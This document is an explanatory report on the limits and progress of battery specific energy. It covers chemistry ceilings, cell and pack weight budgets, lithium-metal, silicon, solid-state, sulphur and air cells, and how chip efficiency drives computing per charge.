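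### The highest ceilings in chemistry

Zu and Li (2011), in *Thermodynamic analysis on energy densities of batteries*, calculated the maximum energy density of 1,172 combinations of reactants. They used the Gibbs free energy of each reaction, which is the most electrical work it can deliver at constant temperature and pressure, so their results don't depend on the cell's construction. The table gives some of these results, along with the mass of reactants that stores one mole of electrons.

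| Reactants | Grams per mole of electrons | Volts | Ceiling (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead and acid | 321 | 2.04 | 170 |
| Graphite and lithium cobalt oxide | 170 | 3.60 | 568 |
| Lithium and sulphur | 23 | 2.28 | 2,654 |
| Lithium and oxygen, forming Li₂O₂ | 23 | 2.96 | 3,457 |
| Lithium and oxygen, forming Li₂O | 15 | 2.91 | 5,217 |
| Lithium and fluorine | 26 | 6.09 | 6,294 |

The change from lead to lithium-ion roughly halved the mass per electron and raised the voltage by three quarters, so the ceiling rose by a factor of 3.3. The high values further down come from reactions without a heavy host. *High-Energy Batteries* recommends the periodic table as a guide to which elements could store a lot of energy, but lithium is already the lightest metal, and fluorine attracts electrons more strongly than any other element. Hydrogen is lighter than lithium, but with oxygen it gives only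 about 1.2 volts, so Zu and Li put that pair at 3,525 Wh/kg.

Their list omits beryllium and oxygen. According to the same data, that pair would reach about 6,400 Wh/kg, 2% more than lithium and fluorine. But beryllium is very toxic, and such a small gain would make no practical difference.

Zu and Li describe the top two combinations as theoretically about ten times better than the lithium-ion batteries of the time. That ratio compares theoretical maximums, since 5,217 and 6,294 Wh/kg are about 9 and 11 times the lithium-ion maximum of 568 Wh/kg. The two maximums were about 25 and 30 times the 210 Wh/kg that actual cells then stored, but no real battery would keep that whole advantage, because it too would need parts that store no energy.

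Both chemistries are also far from practical use. Fluorine is a toxic, highly corrosive gas. Researchers worked intensively on lithium–oxygen cells in the 2010s, but Gao and Gallant explain that oxygen reacts with the organic liquids in the cell, so recharging can't fully reverse the discharge. When they reviewed the field, no cell had a charging voltage or cycle life good enough for a product.

These ceilings apply to batteries that carry all their reactants. A petrol engine takes its oxygen from the air, so only the fuel's weight counts, and octane, one of the main components of petrol, holds over 12,000 Wh/kg. Including the oxygen's weight lowers this to 2,866 Wh/kg in Zu and Li's data, little more than for lithium and sulphur. Much of fuel's advantage over batteries therefore comes from not having to carry the oxygen.

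### The doublings that remain

A typical good battery cell today stores about 250 Wh/kg, and the best on sale store 450. The next table shows how many times each figure could double before reaching each ceiling.

| Ceiling | Doublings from 250 Wh/kg | Doublings from 450 Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel-rich cathode and lithium metal (720) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Lithium and sulphur (2,654) | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Lithium and oxygen (5,217) | 4.4 | 3.5 |
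| Lithium and fluorine (6,294) | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled more than 26 times since the early microprocessors. The specific energy of an ordinary battery cell can double fewer than five more times, even with no casing and with lithium–fluorine, the most energetic chemistry on Zu and Li's list. If specific energy doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would reach that limit in a little over nine years.

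Srinivasan's estimate of eight years was slightly too short, because four doublings in that time would take batteries from 180 Wh/kg in 2010 past the ceiling for sulphur but not the one for oxygen. Reaching the lithium–fluorine ceiling from 180 Wh/kg would take about ten years.

But the ceiling doesn't explain why batteries have improved by only 3% to 4% a year. At 4% a year, an ordinary cell would need 82 years to get from 250 Wh/kg to the ceiling of 6,294 Wh/kg. A lead–acid battery stores about 50 Wh/kg, seven doublings below the ceiling, and in more than a century manufacturers have achieved little more than two of them with ordinary cells. The ceiling rules out sustained rapid growth, but a few quick doublings were physically possible, so something else must have slowed the ones that happened.

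### Why each step takes so long

According to Srinivasan, chip makers could improve one material, silicon, for decades by printing finer patterns on it. From 1995 to 2010, the nominal feature size fell from 350 nanometres to 32, enough to fit about 120 times as many transistors into the same area. Lithium-ion cells started in the early 1990s at about a quarter of their maximum specific energy. After they doubled to half of that maximum, further gains from better packing became difficult, and batteries needed new materials. A new material has to last long, be safe, deliver enough power and cost little, so Srinivasan thought it unrealistic to expect one every two years.

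Koh and Magee suggested a more general reason for the difference between energy and information technology, drawing on Whitney, an MIT engineer who had asked why machines are harder to design than chips. By his figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts in three years, while an aircraft with as many parts might take 5,000 people five years.

Whitney argues that the parts of a chip don't disturb each other because they pass on signals but draw almost no power from one another. A circuit therefore works the same way wherever designers put it, so they can test it once and reuse it millions of times. In a machine that handles a lot of power, the parts do affect each other. An engine behaves differently once it drives a load, and side effects such as heat and vibration can be as powerful as the useful output, so engineers who improve one part have to check the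 others again. Koh and Magee argue that systems made of independent modules progress faster because different teams can improve different modules at the same time.

The parts of a battery cell depend on one another, like the parts of the machines Whitney wrote about. *High-Energy Batteries* describes cell design as choosing the two electrodes first and then looking for an electrolyte that suits them. A cathode with a higher voltage may therefore need a new electrolyte, which must also work with the existing anode.

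Still, this explanation can't be complete. Flywheels are mechanical, so by Whitney's reasoning they should improve especially slowly, but in Koh and Magee's data their specific energy grew about four times as fast as that of batteries. Koh and Magee offer modularity only as a possible explanation. Modularity fits the general contrast between chips and machines better than the differences among ways of storing energy.

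Modularity has also become less of an advantage for chips. Whitney noted that too many hot components close together can disturb each other, and this became a much bigger problem once Dennard scaling ended. A designer who adds a circuit now has to consider how much heat the rest of the chip produces.

### Age, demand and investment

Koh and Magee's data are evidence against another common explanation, that batteries are an old technology that has used up its easy improvements while computing is young. Information technology was already progressing faster than energy technology in the 19th century, when the telegraph was the leading way to send messages. Of the 14 measures they tracked across the two fields, only engine power per dollar clearly levelled off, and they suspect this was because engines also had to become cleaner, quieter and more economical.

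Individual battery technologies level off, as lithium cobalt oxide with graphite has. The steady long-term trend doesn't guarantee that new chemistries will always arrive in time to replace them, and the number of light elements is limited.

Weak demand is harder to rule out. Before mobile phones and laptops became common in the 1990s, few buyers would pay much extra for a lighter rechargeable battery. In *Is There a Moore's Law for Batteries?*, Kaschmitter (2013), who worked at the battery company PolyStor, also considered the difference in investment, which he put at trillions of dollars for transistors and billions for batteries. He judged that the lack of a market was no longer a valid explanation by 2013 and that the lack of investment had become a weaker one over the previous decade.

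Koh and Magee also say that they haven't ruled out differences in demand as an explanation, but they reject explanations that apply only to certain periods, because information technology progressed faster in every period they studied. Demand seems to have had some effect, but not a large one. Since demand grew, the specific energy of lithium-ion cells has risen about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the long-term trend for batteries. Even if demand, rather than the new chemistry, caused all of that difference, it is small compared with the 41% a year that Moore's law requires.

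To speed up battery progress, the US Department of Energy set a target that Kaschmitter's slides describe as five times the energy at a fifth of the cost within five years, or about 1,000 Wh/kg by 2017. Meeting it required energy density to grow 38% a year, almost the pace of Moore's law. In 2018 near-best commercial cells stored a little over 250 Wh/kg. No amount of investment could have met the target with a nickel-rich cathode and lithium metal, because that pair of electrodes has a ceiling of 720 Wh/kg. The missed target alone is weak evidence of what more money could achieve over a longer time.

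## From battery chemistry to a finished battery pack

A weight budget shows how much energy per kilogram a battery loses to the cell and pack parts that store no energy. It also helps explain how laboratories have built cells of 600 to 700 Wh/kg, and why many of them wear out so quickly.

### A weight budget for one ampere-hour

At a given voltage, a cell's specific energy depends on how many grams it needs for each ampere-hour of charge. Liu, Jamadon and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering constraints in rechargeable batteries from material performance to full cell validation*, divide this weight into four parts:

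m / Q = 1/(f_p q_p) + r/(f_n q_n) + e + o

Here m is the mass of the cell in grams and Q is the charge it delivers in ampere-hours. The first term represents the cathode. Each gram of its active material stores a charge of q_p, and f_p is the active material's share of the electrode coating, which also contains binder and carbon. The second term represents the anode, with q_n and f_n defined in the same way, and r is the anode's capacity divided by the cathode's. The terms e and o are the grams per ampere-hour of electrolyte and of everything else (foils, separator, tabs and casing). The specific energy in Wh/kg is 1,000 times the average voltage divided by m/Q.

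A cell might pair a nickel-rich cathode that stores 0.2 ampere-hours per gram of active material with a graphite anode that stores 0.36. If both coatings are 95% active material and the anode has 10% spare capacity to keep lithium metal from building up on its surface during charging, the cathode weighs 5.3 grams per ampere-hour and the anode 3.2. Electrolyte adds 1.5 grams and other parts add 3.0, for a total of 13.0 grams per ampere-hour. At 3.65 volts, this cell stores about 280 Wh/kg.

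These inputs are illustrative but close to those of real cells. The two coatings make up 65% of the weight. Nepal and Dhakal put that share at about 63% for cylindrical car cells and 75% for the flat pouch cells in Volkswagen's ID.3.

The table compares this cell with two others. In the second column, a thin layer of lithium metal replaces the graphite and holds twice as much lithium as one discharge needs. The third column shows a laboratory cell from Tsinghua University. *Tailoring polymer electrolyte solvation for 600 Wh kg−1 lithium batteries* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to work out its budget. The cell has no anode material when built, so lithium from the cathode settles on bare copper foil when the cell charges.

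| Grams per ampere-hour | Graphite (illustrative) | Lithium metal (illustrative) | Tsinghua cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathode | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| Anode | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Electrolyte | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Everything else | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Total | 13.0 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Average voltage | 3.65 | 3.8 | 3.45 |
| Specific energy (Wh/kg) | 280 | 370 | 604 |

If they contained only active material, the graphite cell would store 470 Wh/kg and the lithium-metal cell 720 Wh/kg. Replacing graphite with lithium metal in the anode raises this limit by more than half, but it raises the finished cell's energy per kilogram by less than a third because the electrolyte, foils and casing weigh as much as before.

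The Tsinghua cell weighs 4.6 grams less per ampere-hour than the illustrative lithium-metal cell. Half of that saving comes from using less foil, separator and casing, and only a third from a better cathode, so much of the cell's record-level energy per kilogram comes from reducing material that stores no energy.

### The weight a pack adds

A pack's specific energy equals that of its cells multiplied by the cells' share of the pack's weight. If cells make up three quarters of that weight (again an illustrative figure), the graphite cell's 280 Wh/kg falls to 210 Wh/kg for the pack. That is less than half of what the active materials alone would store. A pack of the lithium-metal cells would store about 280 Wh/kg, the same as a bare graphite cell.

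A team at Tianjin University has done much better than this in the laboratory. *Delocalized electrolyte design enables 600 Wh kg−1 lithium metal pouch cells* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a lithium-metal pack that held 3,904 Wh at 480.9 Wh/kg, so it weighed about 8 kg. Ordinary cells of that weight would hold only about 2,000 Wh, even without counting the weight of packaging. The team reports stable operation over 25 cycles, less than a month of daily charging.

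Some experimental cells would also need heavier packs because they work only under pressure. The Tsinghua team clamped its cell at 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The cell measures 85 by 45 millimetres and weighs about 51 grams, so the clamp pressed on it with a force equal to the weight of 390 kg. The figure of 604 Wh/kg excludes the clamp. This is the usual practice, since Liu and colleagues recommend counting such hardware as part of the pack. One clamp can hold a whole stack of cells, but it still has to be strong.

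### Why thicker electrodes are slower

Thicker coatings reduce the foil and separator needed per ampere-hour. If these account for 2 of the graphite cell's 3 grams of other parts per ampere-hour, doubling the thickness of both coatings saves 1 gram per ampere-hour and raises the specific energy from 280 to about 304 Wh/kg, a gain of 8%.

But the ions then have farther to travel. The time they take to diffuse through an electrode is roughly

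t ≈ L² / D

where L is the thickness and D measures how easily ions move through the electrode's pores. Doubling the thickness quadruples the time. If the cell has to discharge faster than its ions can move, the deeper parts of the electrode contribute little, and some of the extra material is dead weight.

According to Nepal and Dhakal, the usual cathode holds 3 to 4 milliampere-hours per square centimetre of foil, while the Tsinghua cathode holds 8. If thickness rises in proportion to capacity, diffusion takes four to seven times as long, because diffusion time grows with the square of thickness. This helps to explain why the team measured 604 Wh/kg over a 20-hour discharge. A phone might use its battery that slowly, but a drone in flight drains its battery much faster.

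Battery engineers express the discharge rate as a multiple of C. A cell empties in an hour at 1C and in 20 hours at 0.05C. In small test cells with a thin coating, the Tsinghua cathode material delivered 290 milliampere-hours per gram (mAh/g) in a slow first discharge, 222 at 0.5C and 191 at 1C. Its capacity was therefore a third lower at 1C than in the slow discharge, even without the added losses of a thick electrode.

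Designers can also make the opposite choice and give up some energy for power. *大连化物所研制高能量密度一次电池功率获突破*, by 杨 (2026), describes a non-rechargeable lithium cell from the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics that stores over 750 Wh/kg when discharged slowly and 656 Wh/kg at 1C. In short bursts at 10C it delivers 4,487 W/kg, enough for a drone that has to brake in a gust. Its developers did not have to make it rechargeable, which is the hardest requirement for a lithium-metal cell.

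### How a lithium anode runs out of lithium

Each time a lithium-metal cell charges, a little of the lithium reacts with the electrolyte or loses contact with the electrode. The share that the cell can use again is its coulombic efficiency, η. To get a charge of Q out of the anode, the cell has to put in Q/η, so each cycle costs Q(1/η − 1). If the cell starts with r times the lithium that one discharge needs, its spare lithium is (r − 1)Q. Dividing the spare by the loss gives the number of cycles until the spare runs out:

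N = η(r − 1) / (1 − η)

With twice the necessary lithium (r = 2) and an efficiency of 99.9%, the cell uses up its lithium reserve in N = 999 cycles.

A cell without spare lithium loses capacity from the first cycle. If it keeps a fraction η of its capacity in each cycle, it retains η^N after N cycles and falls to 80% much sooner than a cell with spare lithium.

| Efficiency | Cycles until twofold lithium has no spare left | Cycles to 80% capacity with no spare |
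|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 332 | 74 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 223 |
| 99.95% | 1,999 | 446 |
| 99.98% | 4,999 | 1,116 |

The Tsinghua cell had no spare, and its capacity fell from 8.96 to 6.66 ampere-hours in 15 cycles. It lost about 2% per cycle, a hundred times too much to last 1,000 cycles.

Lithium is so light that carrying more of it looks like an easy way to make a cell last longer. With five times the necessary amount and 99.9% efficiency, the illustrative cell would last about 4,000 cycles and still store 340 Wh/kg. *Ultrathin Li Metal Anodes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar calculation, in which a cell with 20 micrometres of lithium lasts just over 1,000 cycles and one with 100 micrometres lasts nearly 5,000.

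The formula leaves out the electrolyte, though, which is also used up when lithium reacts. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which cells with 20 micrometres of lithium outlasted cells with 100, because the thicker metal built up a thicker layer of reaction products. The formula gives the longest life the lithium supply allows, but the cell may fail earlier for other reasons.

### Silicon anodes

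Silicon is the first of the new anode materials to reach ordinary buyers. It forms an alloy with lithium that holds up to 3.75 lithium atoms for each silicon atom, more than 20 times as many per atom as graphite holds. Silicon swells by up to about 300% as it absorbs lithium, while graphite swells by less than 15%.

The swelling cracks the silicon, disconnects some of it from the foil, and breaks the thin layer of reaction products that protects the anode from the electrolyte. The newly exposed silicon reacts with the electrolyte and forms more of this layer, which uses up lithium in every cycle.

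Laboratory tests often hide this loss. Nepal and Dhakal give the example of a silicon anode that kept 52% of its capacity after 1,000 cycles, even though its efficiency was only 99.5%. The researchers had tested it against lithium metal, which replaced the lithium the silicon lost. In a complete cell with a fixed supply of lithium, the same efficiency would leave less than 1% of the capacity after 1,000 cycles.

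Silicon cells also age when they are not in use. Traces of water in the electrolyte produce hydrofluoric acid, which attacks silicon but hardly affects graphite. Car makers want cells that last ten years. Nepal and Dhakal report that graphite cells can last more than 15 years, while cells with even a little silicon typically degrade within one or two.

They estimate that a nickel-rich cathode gives 315 Wh/kg with graphite and 395 Wh/kg with silicon that reaches 30% of its theoretical capacity. Even silicon that reached its full theoretical capacity would give less than 500 Wh/kg, because the cathode still accounts for most of the weight. At about 3.4 volts, a 450 Wh/kg cell like those from Amprius weighs about 7.6 grams per ampere-hour. If its cathode were like the one in the illustrative budget, everything else could weigh only 2.3 grams per ampere-hour, compared with 7.7 in the graphite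 cell. Amprius must therefore use a better cathode, very thin inactive parts, or both. Nepal and Dhakal warn that prototypes near 500 Wh/kg may rely on making these parts so thin that the cell becomes weaker and less safe.

Phone makers use much less silicon. Their "silicon-carbon" batteries contain a small percentage of it mixed into the graphite, according to Engadget's *What is a silicon carbon battery*. The first phone with such a battery, from the Chinese company Honor in 2023, had a 12.8% advantage in energy density, according to BGR's *5 Android Phones That Use Silicon-Carbon Batteries Instead Of Lithium-Ion*.

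Capacities have risen quickly since then. *Silicon-carbon batteries have changed the game* (Triggs, 2026) describes phones with 8,000 and even 10,000 milliampere-hours, where 5,000 used to be normal. At about 3.8 volts, 8,000 milliampere-hours is 30 Wh. Samsung adopted the technology for three folding phones in July 2026. *Samsung's new foldables are the first Galaxy phones with silicon-carbon batteries* (Simons, 2026) reports that Samsung says battery health will be consistent with that of earlier models.

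A battery's capacity can double without its energy density doubling. In the illustrative budget, even a weightless anode would raise the energy per kilogram by only a third. Part of the increase in phone battery capacity must therefore come from heavier batteries or from improvements elsewhere in the cell.

### Lithium metal and the 711 Wh/kg cell

In a lithium-metal anode, lithium forms a metal layer on the foil when the cell charges and dissolves when it discharges. The layer forms unevenly and can grow thin needles called dendrites. A dendrite that pierces the separator causes a short circuit and possibly a fire. One that breaks off leaves "dead" lithium, which no longer takes part in the reaction. The Canadian company Moli Energy sold lithium-metal batteries in the late 1980s but had to recall them because of safety problems. Sony's 1991 graphite anode was the safer alternative.

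Li, Yang and colleagues at the Institute of Physics in Beijing reported the best measured result, 711.3 Wh/kg and 1,654 Wh/L, in *A 700 W⋅h⋅kg−1 Rechargeable Pouch Type Lithium Battery* (2023). According to Dumé (2023), in *Lithium-ion batteries break energy density record*, they combined an extremely thin layer of lithium with a very thick cathode, which held more than 10 milliampere-hours per square centimetre. They also made the foils as thin as possible and used very little electrolyte.

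The 711 Wh/kg cell used a lithium-rich manganese oxide cathode, which stores charge in its oxygen atoms as well as its metal atoms, so the 720 Wh/kg ceiling for a nickel-rich cathode with lithium metal does not apply to it. If we take the 290 mAh/g and 3.45 volts of the Tsinghua cell, which uses the same kind of cathode material, the ceiling is about 930 Wh/kg. The 711 Wh/kg cell reached roughly three quarters of that, an unusually high share.

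Quan Li, the study's first author, told Dumé that cells that store this much energy still lag behind commercial ones in cycle life and that practical use will take considerable time. He and his colleagues also see an unavoidable trade-off among energy, cycle life, power and safety.

No later cell has clearly beaten the record. In February 2026, a team at Nankai University reported cells that stored over 700 Wh/kg and still delivered nearly 400 Wh/kg at −50 °C, according to ECNS's *Major battery breakthrough paving way for EV upgrade* (2026). The team replaced the oxygen-based solvent in the electrolyte with a fluorinated one that binds lithium less tightly. TechSpot's *Experimental lithium-metal battery delivers 700 Wh/kg and works in extreme cold* puts the lithium anode's efficiency at up to 99.7%. Even at 99.7%, a cell that starts with twice the lithium it needs would use up the spare lithium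 in about 330 cycles.

Researchers have made clearer progress in how long such cells last. The Tianjin team kept cells of 604 and 618 Wh/kg stable for 100 and 90 cycles, respectively. In *Additive strongly-coordinated solvation structure*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University in Beijing added 1% of a new compound to an ordinary electrolyte. The compound breaks down first and forms a protective layer on both electrodes. ClubAlfa's *La Cina rompe la barriera dei 600 Wh/kg* also mentions a newer Tsinghua cell at 652 Wh/kg. The table lists these cells by specific energy.

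| Cell | Wh/kg | Reported life |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang, nickel-rich cathode, charged to 4.3 V | 516 | 80% of capacity after 200 cycles |
| Beihang, nickel-rich cathode, charged to 4.5 V | 551 | 80% after 180 cycles |
| Beihang, lithium-rich cathode | 603 | 80% after 60 cycles |
| Tsinghua, 2025, no anode material | 604 | 74% after 15 cycles |
| Tianjin, little electrolyte | 604 | stable over 100 cycles |
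| Tianjin, even less electrolyte | 618 | stable over 90 cycles |
| Tsinghua, 2026 | 652 | 94.5% after 28 cycles |

The teams tested their cells under different conditions, so the fairest comparison is among the three Beihang cells. Charging the same kind of cell to a higher voltage raised its specific energy from 516 to 551 Wh/kg by drawing more lithium out of the cathode. The higher voltage cut the cell's life from 90 cycles to fewer than 20 with the ordinary electrolyte, but shortened it only slightly with the additive. The better cells eventually failed because they ran out of electrolyte, while their lithium remained smooth and dense.

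These tests were also slow. The 603 Wh/kg cell took about ten hours to charge and about ten to discharge, and the 551 Wh/kg cell took about ten hours to charge and two to discharge.

Measuring only capacity also makes lithium-rich cathodes look more durable than they are. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *From theoretical energy to practical utilization*, note that the cathodes' voltage falls with use, so a cell's energy falls faster than its capacity. In one of the Tsinghua team's small test cells, capacity fell to 80% over 200 cycles while the voltage dropped by 1.54 millivolts per cycle, or 0.31 volts in total. The energy per discharge would therefore have fallen to about 73%.

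More moderate designs last longer. *Engineering thin 3D Li-composite foil negative electrodes with high mechanical toughness* describes a pouch cell with nearly twice the lithium it needs and more electrolyte than the record cells. The cell kept 91.7% of its capacity over 300 cycles at 0.5C, still short of the 1,000 cycles car makers want.

None of the cells in the table is a product. The closest to practical use may be a 500 Wh/kg aircraft cell that the Chinese manufacturer CATL announced in 2023. According to ClubAlfa, an aviation system using this cell passed a test in August 2026 in which one cell overheated without setting off its neighbours. The lithium-rich cathode may first reach the market in cells without a lithium-metal anode. Kothari reports in *'Most Companies Are Struggling'* that General Motors plans to use cathodes of this family in its large trucks from 2028, mainly because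 manganese is cheaper than nickel and cobalt.

### Solid electrolytes

A solid-state battery replaces the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, such as a ceramic, a sulphide or a polymer. The solid stores no energy, so it can raise specific energy only indirectly, by making a lithium-metal anode safe enough to use. Many "semi-solid" or "quasi-solid" cells still contain some liquid. In the 2025 Tsinghua cell, for example, a liquid makes up 30% of the ingredients of the polymer electrolyte.

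The Tsinghua team's safety tests support replacing liquid electrolytes. Cells with the polymer began to heat themselves at 85 °C and went into thermal runaway, an uncontrolled rise in temperature, at 216 °C, compared with 34 °C and 123 °C for cells with a liquid electrolyte. A fully charged polymer cell did not catch fire when the team drove a nail through it.

Unlike a liquid electrolyte, a solid electrolyte doesn't flow into gaps. During discharge, lithium leaves the surface of the anode faster than the remaining metal can fill the space, so small voids form. If half of the surface loses contact, the current through the other half doubles, which makes further damage there more likely. Pressure closes the voids, but it can also push lithium into cracks in the electrolyte.

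A thick solid electrolyte also cancels the benefit of the lithium. Wang and colleagues calculate that with a common sulphide electrolyte, both the electrolyte and the lithium must be thinner than about 100 micrometres for the cell to exceed the 300 Wh/kg of a conventional one. If both are thinner than 50 micrometres, the cell can exceed 450 Wh/kg. Inorganic solid electrolytes are generally 200 to 300 micrometres thick.

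Some solid-state cells reach these levels. Libertatea's *Chinezii au inventat o baterie solid-state pentru mașini electrice* reports a pouch cell of 451.5 Wh/kg from the Institute of Metal Research in China. The same researchers report 700 cycles at 20C, or about three minutes per charge, but for the battery material, not the pouch cell. The article also quotes Ganfeng Lithium, a Chinese supplier, as saying that its 400 Wh/kg solid-state cell has passed 1,100 cycles. If independent tests confirm that figure at a useful discharge rate, the cell would combine energy and cycle life better than any lithium-metal cell in the table above.

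SMM's *Solid‑State Batteries* (2026) reports that semi-solid cells are already used in commercial vehicles, energy storage and electric aircraft, while manufacturers are still building pilot lines for all-solid cells. The all-solid industry is small. China produced 70 tonnes of sulphide electrolyte from January to August 2026, and in August the factories making it ran at under 6% of capacity. If we assume, for illustration, that each ampere-hour takes 3 grams of electrolyte, 70 tonnes would be enough for fewer than 2,000 electric cars.

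Announcements give an impression of faster progress:

| Company or government | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hongqi, with Nankai University | Cars with semi-solid cells above 500 Wh/kg in mass production by the end of 2026 |
| Samsung SDI | Mass production of all-solid cells in the second half of 2027 |
| BYD | First car with a solid-state battery in 2027 |
| Honda and QuantumScape | Start of production in 2027 |
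| Chinese government | First large-scale use of all-solid batteries by 2030 |

The first entry comes from ECNS and the second from Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026). The BYD date comes from Johnson's *BYD is 'leading' the solid-state battery race* (2026), and the Honda date from Hively's *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology* (2026).

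These dates warrant caution. Hawkins (2026), in *Solid-State Production Timelines*, observes that every major company in the field has named a year for the first customer's car, and that the years keep changing. Popa (2026) reports in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* that CATL, which would gain from optimism, rates the technology's readiness at four out of nine. Robert Lee, who runs LG Energy Solution's business in North America, told Kothari that small solid-state cells are feasible but that most companies are struggling to make large ones. He expects solid-state cells in phones about a decade before cars. Small machines could therefore benefit first, including the robots for which some manufacturers already plan solid-state packs.

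### Lithium–sulphur

Sulphur is cheap, and its theoretical limit with lithium is 2,654 Wh/kg, several times that of any lithium-ion electrode pair. In these cells, lithium reacts with the sulphur in several steps to form lithium sulphide, instead of slipping into a host material. The intermediate polysulphides dissolve in a liquid electrolyte and drift to the anode, where they react with the lithium. This wastes sulphur and damages the anode.

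The weight of the other materials helps explain why a real lithium-sulphur cell stores so much less energy per kilogram than the theoretical ceiling. Liu and colleagues give an example in which each gram of sulphur delivers 1 ampere-hour and needs 3.6 grams of electrolyte. Sulphur conducts electricity poorly, so it must also be mixed with carbon. If sulphur makes up 70% of the coating, the cathode weighs 1.4 grams per ampere-hour, far less than the 5.3 grams of the nickel-rich cathode. Adding the electrolyte, 0.5 grams of lithium and the same 3.0 grams of other parts as before brings the total to 8.5 grams per ampere-hour. But the cell delivers only about 2.1 volts, so it stores about 250 Wh/kg, less than the illustrative graphite cell.

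Because of its lower voltage, a lithium–sulphur cell needs about 1.7 times as much charge as a graphite cell to deliver the same energy. If each ampere-hour requires the same amount of foil and casing, the cell also needs about 1.7 times as much of both. Halving the mass of the electrolyte and the other inactive parts would bring the example cell to about 400 Wh/kg, provided that the sulphur still reacted completely with so little liquid.

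A solid electrolyte stops the polysulphides from drifting. Space Daily's *A 2025 solid-state lithium–sulfur study hit about 505 Wh/kg* (2026) describes a cell of this type. To reach that energy density at 2.1 volts, the cell must have weighed 4.2 grams per ampere-hour. But sulphur swells as it turns into lithium sulphide, and the solid particles have to stay in contact throughout.

Such results depend on what the weight includes. *Bidirectional Soft Catalysts for Improved Power Performance of Li‐S Batteries* uses a formula that counts the electrodes, interlayer, separator and electrolyte but not the casing, so its per-weight figures are higher than they would be for a complete cell. In August 2026, Nepal and Dhakal described sulphur cathodes as not yet commercialized.

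### Lithium–air

A lithium–air cell takes its oxygen from the surrounding air, as a petrol engine does, so it carries only one of its two reactants. ClubAlfa gives its theoretical energy as about 12,000 Wh/kg, comparable to petrol. That figure includes only the mass of the lithium in the charged cell. At 2.96 volts, the theoretical maximum is about 11,400 Wh/kg for lithium alone, but it falls to 3,457 Wh/kg when we include the oxygen in the lithium peroxide that forms.

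A lithium–air cell gets heavier as it discharges because it keeps the oxygen it reacts with, storing it as lithium peroxide for recharging, whereas an engine expels its exhaust. An aircraft powered by such a battery would land heavier than it took off, since each gram of lithium that reacts becomes 3.3 grams of peroxide.

The peroxide also makes the cell fail. It is a solid that builds up in the pores of the cathode, where it blocks the oxygen and covers the surface where the reaction takes place. Side reactions with the carbon, the electrolyte and the lithium leave other deposits that are even harder to remove, so charging takes much more energy than the cell released on discharge. Ordinary air also contains water and carbon dioxide, which both react with lithium. A practical battery would need equipment to clean the air or a tank of pure oxygen, and Liu and colleagues argue that the calculation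 should include this weight too.

CATL has declared a strategic interest in lithium–air batteries, according to ClubAlfa, but their energy density of 12,000 Wh/kg is still theoretical. Even the non-rechargeable Dalian cell stores just about a sixteenth of that, at over 750 Wh/kg.

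## How much computing one battery charge buys

Batteries improve slowly, but the computing they can power has grown much faster because chips need less energy for each operation. Computing per charge is stored energy times operations per joule. If stored energy grows by 4% a year and operations per joule by 24%, computing per charge grows by a factor of 1.04 × 1.24 = 1.29, or 29% a year, and doubles every 2.7 years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, ln 1.04 + ln 1.24 = 0.039 + 0.215, so about 15% of the growth comes from the battery. After ten years at these rates, the battery stores 1.5 times as much energy, the chip does 8.6 times as many operations per joule, and the device does almost 13 times as much computing per charge.

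The 4% is the upper end of the range for long-lived cells. The 24% is a recent average for computers of all kinds, and that rate has changed a lot over time.

### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century. At that rate, a fixed computing task needs about 1/80 as much battery charge after ten years. In 2016, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. At that slower rate, the same task needs about 1/14 as much charge after ten years.

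Much of the slowdown came from the end of Dennard scaling, after which smaller transistors no longer used proportionally less power. Koomey expected most users not to notice for about a decade, because ordinary computers are idle most of the time and designers could still cut idle power. Those savings don't help while a language model is writing, because the chip is busy the whole time.

*Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (Pinto, Brockway and colleagues, 2026) estimated the efficiency of the world's desktops, laptops, servers, smartphones and supercomputers from 1975 to 2022. For each type of machine, the study multiplied the number in use by average speed and hours of use, then compared the result with the electricity consumed. Efficiency rose by seven orders of magnitude, an average of 40% a year. It grew by 30% a year until 1983, by 53% from 1983 to 2005, and by 24% from 2013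 to 2022. These figures imply growth of about 38% a year from 2005 to 2013.

The 24% figure is an average across all machines in use, including old ones. Laptops and desktops hardly improved after 2013, while smartphones improved quickly and took over more of the computing. Some of the growth therefore comes from people switching from laptops to phones, which doesn't improve the battery life of any particular phone.

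AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, have improved faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts Nvidia's H100 at up to 1.4 trillion operations per second per watt, or 1.4 trillion operations per joule. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which has entries as recent as September 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated a doubling every 3.0 years, or 26% a year. The newer figure is for the leading chips, which may explain part of the difference.

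The next table combines each of these rates with a battery that improves by 4% a year.

| Operations per joule | Growth per year | Computing per charge, growth per year | Battery's share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law before 2000 | 55% | 62% | 8% |
| Leading AI accelerators | 40% | 46% | 10% |
| Koomey's law after 2000 | 31% | 36% | 13% |
| Machine-learning GPUs, older estimate | 26% | 31% | 15% |
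| All computers, 2013 to 2022 | 24% | 29% | 15% |

The battery's share of the gain in computing per charge grows as chips improve more slowly. Even at the lowest rate of chip improvement here, the chip contributes more than five times as much as the battery.

### How far chips are from the physical limit

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives it as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

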